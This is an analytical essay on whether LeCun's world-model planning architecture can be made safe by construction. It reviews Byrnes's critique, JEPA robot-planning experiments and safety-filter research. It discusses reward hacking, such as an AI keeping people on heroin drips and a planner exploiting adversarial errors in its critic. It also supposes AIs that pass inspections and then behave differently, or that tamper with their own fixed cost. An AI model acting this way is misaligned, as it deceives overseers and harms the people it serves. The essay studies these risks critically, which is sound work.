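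LeCun's list balances these selfish drives with social ones, such as a liking for human company. Byrnes doubts that the social drives would reliably win, since people have both and often act selfishly. His larger objection is that nobody has written the social drives down, so he tries to do it himself and invites LeCun to correct any wrong guesses.

In his version, engineers record video of the robot and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether it is in their company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A weighted average combines the ratings into a single score, with pain lowering it. The engineers train a network to predict the score for any frame, freeze it so that later training can't change it, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

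Byrnes then imagines that the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, so that in their delirium they repeatedly thank it for leaving the drip on. The table compares his ratings for that scene with invented ratings for an ordinary family dinner, giving each question equal weight.

| Question | Family dinner | People on drips |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with humans | 8 | 10 |
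| Humans nearby feel joy | 7 | 10 |
| In the company of humans | 10 | 10 |
| A human is giving praise | 3 | 10 |
| A human is in pain (subtracted) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 40 |

The network made no mistakes in the right-hand column. The patients really are close by, euphoric, grateful and free of pain. The questions left out everything else that matters to people, such as consent and being able to get on with their lives. An engineer who read the example could add a question about consent, but the planner would then look for the scene that scores best on six questions, which still leave out the other things that matter.

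Byrnes doesn't claim that the AI would certainly do this. He notes that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, however pleasant it might be, but he thinks some failure of this general kind is pretty likely. LeCun's agent may be more prone to it than Byrnes is, because the intrinsic cost can score states that the world model predicts. The agent could therefore discover how well the drips score without trying them.

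A different failure occurs when the network misreads the scene. In Byrnes's example, the AI finds that films of happy people lower its cost, and starts to make its own. While adjusting the settings, it finds a strange texture that makes the frozen network give an absurdly good score, and plays that film in a loop. Researchers use the term adversarial examples for inputs like this, which fool a network and are found by searching for its weak points. Here the planner does the searching as it looks for the plan with the lowest cost, so if the critic misjudges some outlandish plan as excellent, the planner can exploit that error.

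Engineers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, so that the agent stays close to situations where people have checked the scores. Byrnes sees some promise in this but thinks the obvious versions would cripple the machine's ability to learn and do research. That could be acceptable for a warehouse robot, which doesn't need original ideas, but not for an AI scientist.

### A fixed rule that reads a changing model

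A reader of the critique objected that the cost in LeCun's design takes the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make misread scenes less common but would make rating harder. People can judge a picture, but the meaning of the numbers in a representation depends on how the model encodes the scene. His example is someone who feels physically well but is psychologically distressed. Raters should approve if the numbers represent her body and disapprove if they represent her mood, but they may be unable to tell which.

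The numbers also change meaning over time, because the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost must stay fixed. Suppose the fortieth number tracks the distance to the nearest person when engineers finalize the guardrail. After another month of training, it might track the brightness of the floor, and the unchanged guardrail would then keep the robot away from dark tiles. Real networks spread such information over many numbers, which makes these changes harder to spot.

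Engineers could freeze the world model too, but then the robot couldn't learn about a new kitchen. If they retrained the cost alongside the model, they would lose the permanence that LeCun wanted as protection against drift. They could also give the guardrail its own fixed sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures distance. That is a good way to stop an arm that is about to hit someone, and factories already use similar devices. But the sensor can't help the planner compare futures, because predicted futures exist only in the world model's own numbers. A second network would have to translate those numbers into distances, and it would go out of date too.

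Roman Leventov, another researcher, proposed in the same discussion that engineers treat "immutable" as "learning very slowly". They could update the higher levels of the world model only between versions, together with the cost and everything else that depends on the model. He thought those levels might need to stay much the same over any five-year period so that people could keep up with the machine. The proposal is coherent, but slow learning is a serious drawback in a design whose main attraction is that it learns how the world works.

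### Could the design be repaired?

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's world model. The controller would record how much of a plan's score normally comes from concern for people and how much from things like power, resources and interest. The right mixture depends on the level of planning. A robot can open a cupboard to look for a knife for practical reasons, but its plan for the whole day should mostly aim at people being content in the evening. If selfish considerations dominated the plan for the day, the controller would raise an alarm and make the agent think again at a higher level.

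The controller would probably catch a robot that was hoarding electricity, but it wouldn't catch the heroin drips, because that plan gets its excellent score from the terms meant to represent concern for people. The alarm uses those same terms to identify altruism, so it would classify the plan as unusually altruistic.

For such cases Leventov proposes extra critics, each trained to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, psychology, game theory or some other discipline. He acknowledges that people disagree about these disciplines and that the work would need something like a Manhattan Project, and he isn't sure a network can learn them by imitation. He doesn't guarantee that the controller would work, and he considers tampering unsolved, since a robot able to alter its own parts could also alter the "immutable" cost. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only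 one person's opinion of good philosophy counted.

LeCun's design isn't provably safe, but Leventov notes in its favor that fine-tuning with human feedback isn't either, so the question is which is safer. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* makes the best case for LeCun's design. Because the agent plans explicitly, an outside check could search each plan for catastrophic states before the agent carried it out, which isn't possible with a system that goes straight from situation to action without a plan.

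This seems an advantage, and it could stop the heroin plan if a person saw the plan in time. But it works only if someone can read the predicted states and each module keeps to its own job. According to the post, if engineers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator could learn behaviour of its own that the plan doesn't show. The post also predicts that thorough checks will become more expensive as the systems become more capable, possibly by a factor of ten or more for each further "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example). That would tempt some companies to skip them.

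### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts started from the same worry. He expected a capable agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, and he doubted that people could keep a much smarter machine submissive. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

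LeCun called this a simpler version of his own idea, and he was partly right. Both men want concern for people to be one of the machine's own motives, so that safety doesn't depend only on outside restraints. But LeCun wanted to hard-wire submission, which Hinton thought would fail. Neither man supplied the formula that Byrnes had asked for two years earlier.

Parental instinct is also an odd model for a rule that must keep to its purpose. LeCun noted in his reply that the instinct extends to other small and helpless creatures. That is harmless when people adopt kittens, but cuckoos exploit it. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's size, because its hard-wired drive responds to a gaping beak and begging calls regardless of whose chick it is. The drive has persisted despite these failures because it has served warblers well on average over a very long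 time.

### Finding the mistakes in time

LeCun's best answer to these examples is that the objectives don't have to be right at the first attempt, just as laws and aircraft designs don't. On this view, Byrnes has listed faults that a test engineer would find and fix. Digital Watch reported that LeCun credits both regulation and careful engineering with helping to make flying safe.

The history of aviation supports LeCun, and it also shows what the method needs. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in flight. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it failed, which showed that metal fatigue was to blame. This worked because the failures were obvious, the operators could withdraw every aircraft, and the fuselage behaved in the tank as it would have in the air.

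A capable planner may not offer any of these advantages. If a robot flatters its owner into charging it, it looks friendly. If a planner's world model covers the inspectors and their tests, its lowest-cost plan may be to pass the tests and then behave differently. LeCun would prefer that models be released openly, but no one can withdraw a model after an open release.

David Robinson, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that companies release powerful models first and fix the safeguards when problems appear. *AI 안전, 시행착오로 해결할 문제 아니다”…전 오픈AI 안전 담당자 경고* (이, 2026) reports his view that this trial and error needs rethinking now that AI has become more powerful. Robinson was criticising the makers of language models, and LeCun could say that his own design would fail less often, but LeCun also has a low opinion of the operators. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO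 di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) quotes him calling incidents like the Hugging Face attack "totally preventable" and reports his view that several laboratories don't understand cybersecurity well enough. If so, the companies that would have to notice a badly written guardrail have already failed to build a decent sandbox.

At a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Gradual progress does help with faults that show up early. Engineers could learn a lot about the dangers of knives, hot pans and toddlers by testing a robot as clever as a cat, but they wouldn't learn much about manipulation, because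 the robot can't manipulate anyone. Faults that need human-level skill first appear in machines that have it, and those machines may also be able to hide them. How dangerous that is depends on how long systems stay at a level where they try to deceive people but do it badly.

LeCun's remaining reply is that other AIs can police a bad one. In the exchange with Russell, he argued that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue machine would beat it if both had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. He made a related point about cyberattacks in Seoul. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said AI might in the long run favour defenders, who usually have more resources and can share what they learn more openly.

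A narrow objective such as "shut down that machine" is easier to write than "be kind", so the police AI might avoid some of the problems Byrnes raises. It still has to recognise a bad machine. It has no evidence against a rogue that behaves well under observation, and two systems that learned from similar data may share the same blind spots. The police AI also needs computing power similar to the rogue's when the rogue acts, so someone must have built it beforehand and kept it running.

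### "Not simple", but engineering

In Seoul LeCun also described how objective-driven systems would check their safety constraints before acting. According to a paraphrase by 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, he granted that this was not technically simple but insisted that engineering could solve it. The English and Korean reports of the event don't include the concession. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him directly on why a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions: "without this ability, how can you make sure that the system will act" safely?

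LeCun is right that a system needs prediction to check its plans. Prediction isn't enough to make the system safe, because the AI with the heroin drips predicts the consequences very well. If the Chinese report is accurate, his position in 2026 is more modest than the promise of "safe by construction" and easier to defend. It still fits a rule about robot arms much better than one about empathy, for which engineers have no measure of success. Byrnes thinks a solution may exist, since human brains contain one. He guesses that it would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but stresses that nobody knows what those lines are. Human kindness may also depend on a human childhood, which developers can't easily give a machine.

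The disagreement is then largely about the order of work. LeCun would build the capable system and improve its objectives along the way. Byrnes compares the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species, and says its designers should stop everything else until they know how to make the species care about people. He fears that researchers could work out, and even publish, how to build a capable and callous machine years before anyone knows how to build a friendly one. LeCun's order is reasonable for warehouse robots, whose mistakes people can see and correct, but for a machine that can do human-level science, it risks a first serious mistake that people don't notice or can't undo.

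## What have tests of planning with learned world models shown?

Researchers have built two of the main parts of LeCun's machine, the world model and the planner, and tested them together on robot arms and in simulators. LeCun co-authored much of this work. Most of the tests leave out the guardrails, so they provide only indirect evidence about his safety claim, by showing how far a planner can rely on a learned model's predictions. A few other teams have added safety rules to such models and counted how often the robots broke the rules.

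### Planners that reach for a goal

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun, tried the approach on real robots. They first trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representation of the missing parts. Such video doesn't show which robot movements would cause the events in it, so the team then froze the video encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the representation of a scene will change after a given movement. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm, paired with a record of the arm's movements.

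The researchers set a task by giving the system a photograph of the finished result. The planner samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the representation of the photograph. It then samples again around those movements and repeats, a procedure called the cross-entropy method. The arm performs only the first movement before the system plans again.

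The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies demonstrated movements without planning.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
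| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The team also ran the same kind of planner on Cosmos, a model that generates video. With Cosmos, the planner never picked up and placed an object, and it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC.

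For tasks that involved picking up and placing objects, the researchers gave their system photographs of two intermediate stages, so people had already done the higher-level planning. They also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, whose authors again include LeCun, showed that a much smaller model could plan too. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. In May 2026 much the same group published a benchmark that runs several methods under identical conditions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, reported these success rates for two simulated tasks, pushing a block into a target position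 (Push-T) and moving a cube with a robot arm:

| Method | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel (plans) | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM (plans) | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM, another JEPA (plans) | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation of expert movements (no planning) | 75% | 84% |

LeCun prefers planning to imitation, and on the Push-T task all three planners did better than the policy trained by imitation. On the cube task, only DINO-WM beat that policy, by two points.

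None of these planners has a guardrail. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel choose actions by minimizing only the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, which is the task term of LeCun's planning formula without the guardrail terms. A person's hand on the table would affect the plan only if it made the predicted final scene look less like the goal photograph. The closest thing to a safety rule is V-JEPA 2-AC's cap of about 13 centimetres on each movement, which Assran and colleagues set because the training data contained few large movements and the model might predict them badly.

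### When does a JEPA recover the true state of the world?

Guardrails depend on whether the representation contains the real positions and angles of things. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that it does under certain conditions.

Suppose a scene depends on N hidden quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which form a list z. A camera turns z into an image in some complicated way, and an encoder turns the image into another list of numbers, h(z). LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, trains the encoder to give similar numbers to two successive views of a scene. To prevent collapse, it also trains the encoder so that the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, across the whole dataset.

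The theorem needs a world in which the hidden quantities are also Gaussian and independent of one another. They must change from one view to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive views are. In that world, the encoder that best meets LeJEPA's demands is h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. In other words, the encoder recovers the true quantities, though it may turn the axes.

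The reason is that distortion makes the encoder's outputs on successive views less alike. Klindt and colleagues split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of the variance. The correlation between an output's values on two successive views is then w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + …, and higher powers of ρ are smaller. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one with a fifth of its variance in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Training increases the correlation and so removes the distortion.

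Conversely, they proved that if the hidden quantities are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only a Gaussian world gives this guarantee. Another result bounds how much the guarantee weakens when a trained encoder meets LeJEPA's requirements only approximately.

For planning, they proved that a planner using an encoder of the form Qz can find the same best plan, at the same cost, as one using the true quantities. The proof assumes that the planner has an exact model of how actions change the state, which in practice another network would have to learn. It also assumes that rotating the axes doesn't change the cost. This holds when the cost is the distance from a state to a goal, because rotating both leaves the distance unchanged. It doesn't hold for a rule such as "keep the arm out of the left half of the table", which depends on a particular direction.

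That gap looks fixable. If only a rotation is unknown, engineers could work it out from a modest number of labelled examples and rewrite the guardrail to match. For a system that met the theorem's conditions, this would largely address Byrnes's worry that people can't tell what the numbers in a representation mean. The engineers would have to do this again after retraining, since a new run could produce a different rotation.

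The team then tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. They measured recovery with R², the share of variation that a linear formula explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95. When a trained policy steered the arm towards goals, R² never rose above 0.5. Both figures appear in the paper and in Tech Times.

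The lower figure measures how much of the representation the true angles explain. But a guardrail depends on the reverse, how well the angles can be read from the representation. On that measure the goal-directed data did better, with 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other at the best setting. At the worst settings, the second joint's R² was about zero, so a guardrail that depended on that joint would have had no usable information about its angle.

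Tech Times also described the favourable data as roughly uniform exploration. The theorem requires a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and in the team's experiments recovery was best for Gaussian data and got worse for flatter distributions. Collecting robot data that covers every position equally would therefore break the condition too.

Most robots gather data while they do a job, and that kind of data gave poor results. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. That is easy in a simulator, but few people would want a kitchen robot to move randomly while it holds a knife, and an accurate guardrail matters most in situations like that.

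### Small changes in the scene

LeCun expects planning to cope with situations that training didn't cover. In the May 2026 benchmark, Maes and colleagues tested this by changing the look of the Push-T task and running the planners again. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 12% when they changed either the colour of the agent that pushes the block or the shape of the block, and to 6% when they changed the background. PLDM's success rate fell by similar amounts after the changes of colour, but a new agent shape didn't lower it. DINO-WM started at only 20%, stayed about the same under some changes, and fell to 4% when the agent's size changed.

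The starting figure of 50.8% is far below LeWorldModel's 94% on the standard task. The two tests must differ in more than colour, perhaps in how the starting positions and goals are chosen, so the fall from 50.8% is a fairer measure of the changes' effect than the fall from 94%. That fall is still steep for a change of colour. The models are small and their training data is narrow, and Maes and colleagues suggest that larger scale and better architectures may both be necessary.

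The failures were also hard to anticipate. The researchers compared the model's prediction errors on plans that worked and plans that failed, with 256 runs at each of four degrees of unfamiliarity, and the two sets of errors largely overlapped. The same group's earlier LeWorldModel paper had measured the model's surprise, meaning the gap between its prediction and what happens next. Surprise rose sharply when objects jumped to a new place, but the rise was small and not statistically significant when objects changed colour. An engineer who used surprise as an alarm might therefore get no warning of the colour changes that ruined the planning.

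### Why a planner finds its model's mistakes

A model's errors are worse on the plans a planner chooses than on a random sample of plans. If 100 plans would each receive a penalty of 10 points, and the model's predictions are off by about one point in either direction, the lowest predicted penalty will be about 7.5 on average. The planner picks that plan because the model underestimated its penalty, though it is no better than the others. With 10,000 plans, the lowest prediction is about 6.1 and the real penalty is still 10. A longer search can therefore improve the prediction while the plan stays the same or gets worse. In real problems some plans are better than others, so the search finds a mixture of good plans and plans whose penalties the model underestimates.

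Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in published world models, including LeWorldModel. They ran the cross-entropy method and carried out its current plan after every round of the search. In a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall, plans made with DINO-WM succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan at round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

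They tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. Nothing in the model's predictions reliably separated the bad plans from the good ones, and the predicted cost did about as well as chance. Restricting the planner to movements within the range of the training data helped in the door task but not with the cube, where the planner combined ordinary movements into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

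For the door task, the team traced the fault to the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images, and the model learned to underestimate its movements by half. Its error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual check would have missed the fault. A robot arm with the same fault might plan to move 10 centimetres and stop 10 centimetres short of someone's hand, but move 20 centimetres and hit it. The plan would satisfy a guardrail that requires the arm to keep its distance from people.

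The team also trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive predicted states, then penalised any plan whose movements didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% they got by correcting the faulty data, and added at most about 3% to the planning time. On the six combinations that had little trouble, it brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered the score.

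Replanning, which LeCun's design already includes, is another defence. In the door task, a shorter search with replanning reached 88% even without the repair. This is good evidence that replanning helps robots finish their tasks, but it is less reassuring about safety, because replanning after hitting a wall doesn't undo the collision.

Errors also add up over longer plans. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on how far a plan can fall short. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a 20-step plan could fall about 20 times as far short as a one-step plan. LeWorldModel plans only over short horizons for this reason, and Assran and colleagues list the same limitation. LeCun proposes planning at several levels, as in his example of a trip from New York to Paris, but the higher levels also use learned models. *CriticJEPA*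 (2026) cites an experiment with a two-level LeWorldModel in which the search exploited errors in the upper level's predictions.

### Planners with safety rules

Other researchers have put safety rules into learned world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways this can fail. In the first, the designers never specified the hazard, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that keeps people on heroin drips. In the second, they specified it correctly but the model predicted too small a cost, as in the door task. This matters for LeCun because better world models would fix only the second kind of failure.

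SafeDreamer, which Weidong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to use a learned world model to train simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The system learned by trial and error, partly inside that model. It kept a separate score for safety violations and raised the weight on that score whenever the average went over a budget. Violations fell close to zero on many tasks. LeCun's penalties would also need a weight, and this method sets one automatically. But, as the survey points out, the budget limits only the average. A robot could make 99 harmless trips, cause damage of 10 on the hundredth, and still meet an average budget of 0.1 per trip.

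Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon University has worked since 2025 on latent safety filters, which can override a robot's planner. In the first version, by Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Bajcsy, people label examples of failure, such as a spilled bag of sweets, and a classifier learns to recognise them in the world model's representation. The system then works out which states lead to failure whatever the robot does next. If the robot is about to enter such a state, the filter replaces its action with a safer one. People can therefore set rules about things that are hard to write as equations. The filter also steps in while a safe action still exists, which deals with a problem that LeCun leaves open.

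But the filter depends on the same learned model as the planner, and outside the training data that model can predict a safe outcome that doesn't happen. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy responded with a version that trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a kind of failure the robot should avoid. This should make a robot more cautious in unfamiliar places, but somewhat less useful there. The filter may also miss mistakes that all the predictors share. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors in the door task, success reached 61%, compared with 76% for their own repair. The five had probably learned some of the same errors from the same data.

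The most direct evidence on hard constraints comes from *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026). Its planner treats safety as a constraint that plans must satisfy in the learned model. It broke the rules less often than standard search methods given the same computing time, but between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. Most of those violations followed a plan that the system had labelled unsafe, which the robot carried out because the researchers hadn't yet built a fallback. Stopping instead might have prevented many of them, which makes the figure less damning. The experiments covered two tasks, with 30 episodes for each setting.

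Adding a separate check has produced better results. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used an already trained JEPA world model to park simulated cars and tractor-trailers. One added network converts the model's predictions into physical motion, and another finds the unsafe areas in the camera image. The system widens the predicted path by a margin based on the motion predictions' errors on test cases, and counts a plan as safe only if the whole widened path is clear. The vehicles parked successfully in 84.4% of car trials, 82.3% of tractor-trailer trials and 99.0% of trials in a photorealistic scene, with no observed safety violations.

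This is the best result for a guardrail on a JEPA, and it supports LeCun's view that engineering can make planning safe. But the margin is only as good as the test cases used to set it, and a planner that exploits errors that make a plan look better than it is can produce plans unlike those cases. The test also involved a parking space, which is much easier to describe than a kitchen full of people.

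It also differs from a guardrail written into the cost function and scored on the representation, because the safety comes mostly from converting predictions back into metres and checking them against a map of obstacles. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a JEPA ranks possible actions and a conventional safety check decides which ones the robot may perform. On the safety guarantee, the paper states, "The JEPA contributes no guarantee whatsoever." The conventional check covers only the hazards that engineers have modelled, so it would miss a glass obstacle that the depth sensor can't see, or a person who steps into the arm's path just after the check.

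### Proofs instead of penalties

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, made a stricter proposal than LeCun's. It called for a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since backed Safeguarded AI, a research programme on the idea, with £59 million.

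LeCun's design already has a world model and a specification, in the form of its cost function. The proposal adds a verifier. LeCun's planner only looks for a low-cost plan among those it tries. Before the machine acts, a verifier would have to show that the plan stays within the limit in every future the model allows, or that the chance of exceeding it is below a stated figure. Someone other than the developer could then check the proof.

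The proposal also requires a world model that people can inspect. This is its larger departure from LeCun's design, since he wants the model to learn from video. Critics of guaranteed safety object that no one has a mathematical model of people and households good enough to prove much about them. Where engineers have good models, as for a vehicle's braking distance, proofs are practical and conventional safety checks already rely on them.

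A proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. A verifier using the model from the door task, which halved every movement, could have certified a plan that ended on the wrong side of the wall. It would still have helped with the other problem, the planner's willingness to trade one cost against another, but not with hazards that the designers never specified.

### What AMI Labs has published

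None of the JEPA work that LeCun has co-authored since 2025 tests whether a planner keeps to a guardrail. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and his 2026 papers on LeWorldModel, LeJEPA and the benchmark give his affiliation as New York University.

AMI Labs has the money to run such a test. Tech Times reported that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected in March 2026 to need about a year to make something usable in real products. The first markets would be healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. As of December 2026, there is no sign that the company has published a guardrail design or any figures on how often a planner violates its guardrails. That isn't surprising for a start-up whose first products are still months away. Its first customers would still need those figures, because a hospital can't put a robot next to patients based only on a claim that it is safe by construction.

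## How have LeCun's predictions about language models turned out?

Nobody has tested LeCun's guardrails on a highly capable machine, but his predictions about language models are old enough to check. He expected the models to remain hard to control and to stall well short of human ability. So far, his prediction about control has held up much better than his prediction about ability.

### The error-accumulation argument

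A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. In his March 2024 slides, LeCun uses e for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, the model goes wrong about once in a thousand tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, is then right only about 37% of the time, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. LeCun concluded that these models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

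The formula assumes that errors are independent, so every token carries the same risk whatever came before it, and that the model never corrects an error. People make many mistakes while writing a long report and still hand in a sound one, because they reread and correct it. The table shows what happens if the model corrects nine errors in ten.

| Length of answer | No errors corrected | Nine in ten corrected |
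|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 37% |

Correction lets the model write ten times as much with the same reliability, but its chance of success still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun could also say that e, the error rate per token in his argument, was only meant to count errors the model fails to repair. A model escapes his conclusion altogether only if its risk per token shrinks as the answer gets longer.

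Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does. They separate "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, whose error rate they expect to approach zero as context builds up. One measurement they cite found that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

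where k is the number of key tokens and the two error rates belong to key and non-key tokens.

Concentrating the errors in key tokens doesn't by itself make a correct answer more likely. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key and carry all the risk, each has an error rate of about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and the answer is still right about 37% of the time. Concentration helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, perhaps because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It is hard to reconcile with their statement that key tokens are a stable share of text, which implies that ten times the text has ten times the key tokens. They admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

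Their evidence from repeated sampling is better. When researchers had a model answer school maths problems several times and took the majority answer, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. In another experiment, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, and its success rate rose from 4% to 74% when it searched a tree of partial solutions. The models evidently had the ability to find the right answers but made mistakes while working towards them. This result also partly supports LeCun, because he wants AI to search among candidates.

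Voting fails when every attempt contains the same mistake, as happens when the model lacks a fact. It should also fail to correct a bad habit that the model picked up in fine-tuning, so methods that make language models more accurate may do little to make them better behaved.

Other research has left the theory unsettled. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in older models accumulated roughly with the square of the length of the text, because the models had learned from human text but had to continue their own. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how quality degrades with length, but its measure assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) accepts that a model cannot roll back an early mistake by itself, and proposes a training method to make such mistakes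 erasable. If that works, the fix would be a change in training rather than the major redesign LeCun called for.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to LeCun's n. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

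If success falls exponentially with length, the error rate per minute of work must have dropped more than 250-fold in about three years. LeCun's formula allows this, because halving the error rate e roughly doubles the length of answer that a model gets right half the time. His slides gave no reason why e should stay the same, so his conclusion that these models are "doomed" doesn't follow.

A 50% success rate is still a poor standard for anyone who has to rely on a model. Under the same exponential assumption, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. LeCun's formula is therefore much better as a warning about letting models work unsupervised than it was as a forecast of what they could do.

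### What he said the models could not do

LeCun made his best-known forecast in 2022. He predicted that even a vastly larger model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because he thought no text explained anything so obvious. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves.

LeCun's larger point, that much of our knowledge comes from the senses rather than from text, has held up better. According to his 2024 slides, a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text used to train a large language model. Counting bytes probably overstates the child's advantage, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next, while text is already a summary of what people found worth writing down. Still, physical tasks are easier to talk about than to do. The robot planners in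 the previous section could fail when a block changed colour, and a chatbot's ability to answer questions about tables would not have prevented that.

In the same slides, LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models are not good for. He said they do help with writing text and code. In Seoul in October 2026, 박 reported, he said that current AI replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He thus made an exception for mathematics, which he had listed as a weakness about two and a half years earlier.

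That exception also counts against the error argument. A mathematical proof is a long chain of steps, and one false step ruins it, so LeCun's formula should apply especially strongly to proofs. Models probably did well in mathematics and software because computers can check the results, for example by running a program's tests. Training can then reward correct work, and the model can find its own mistakes. If checking is the reason, progress may be slower where no such test exists, and nobody can quickly test whether a plan respects what people want.

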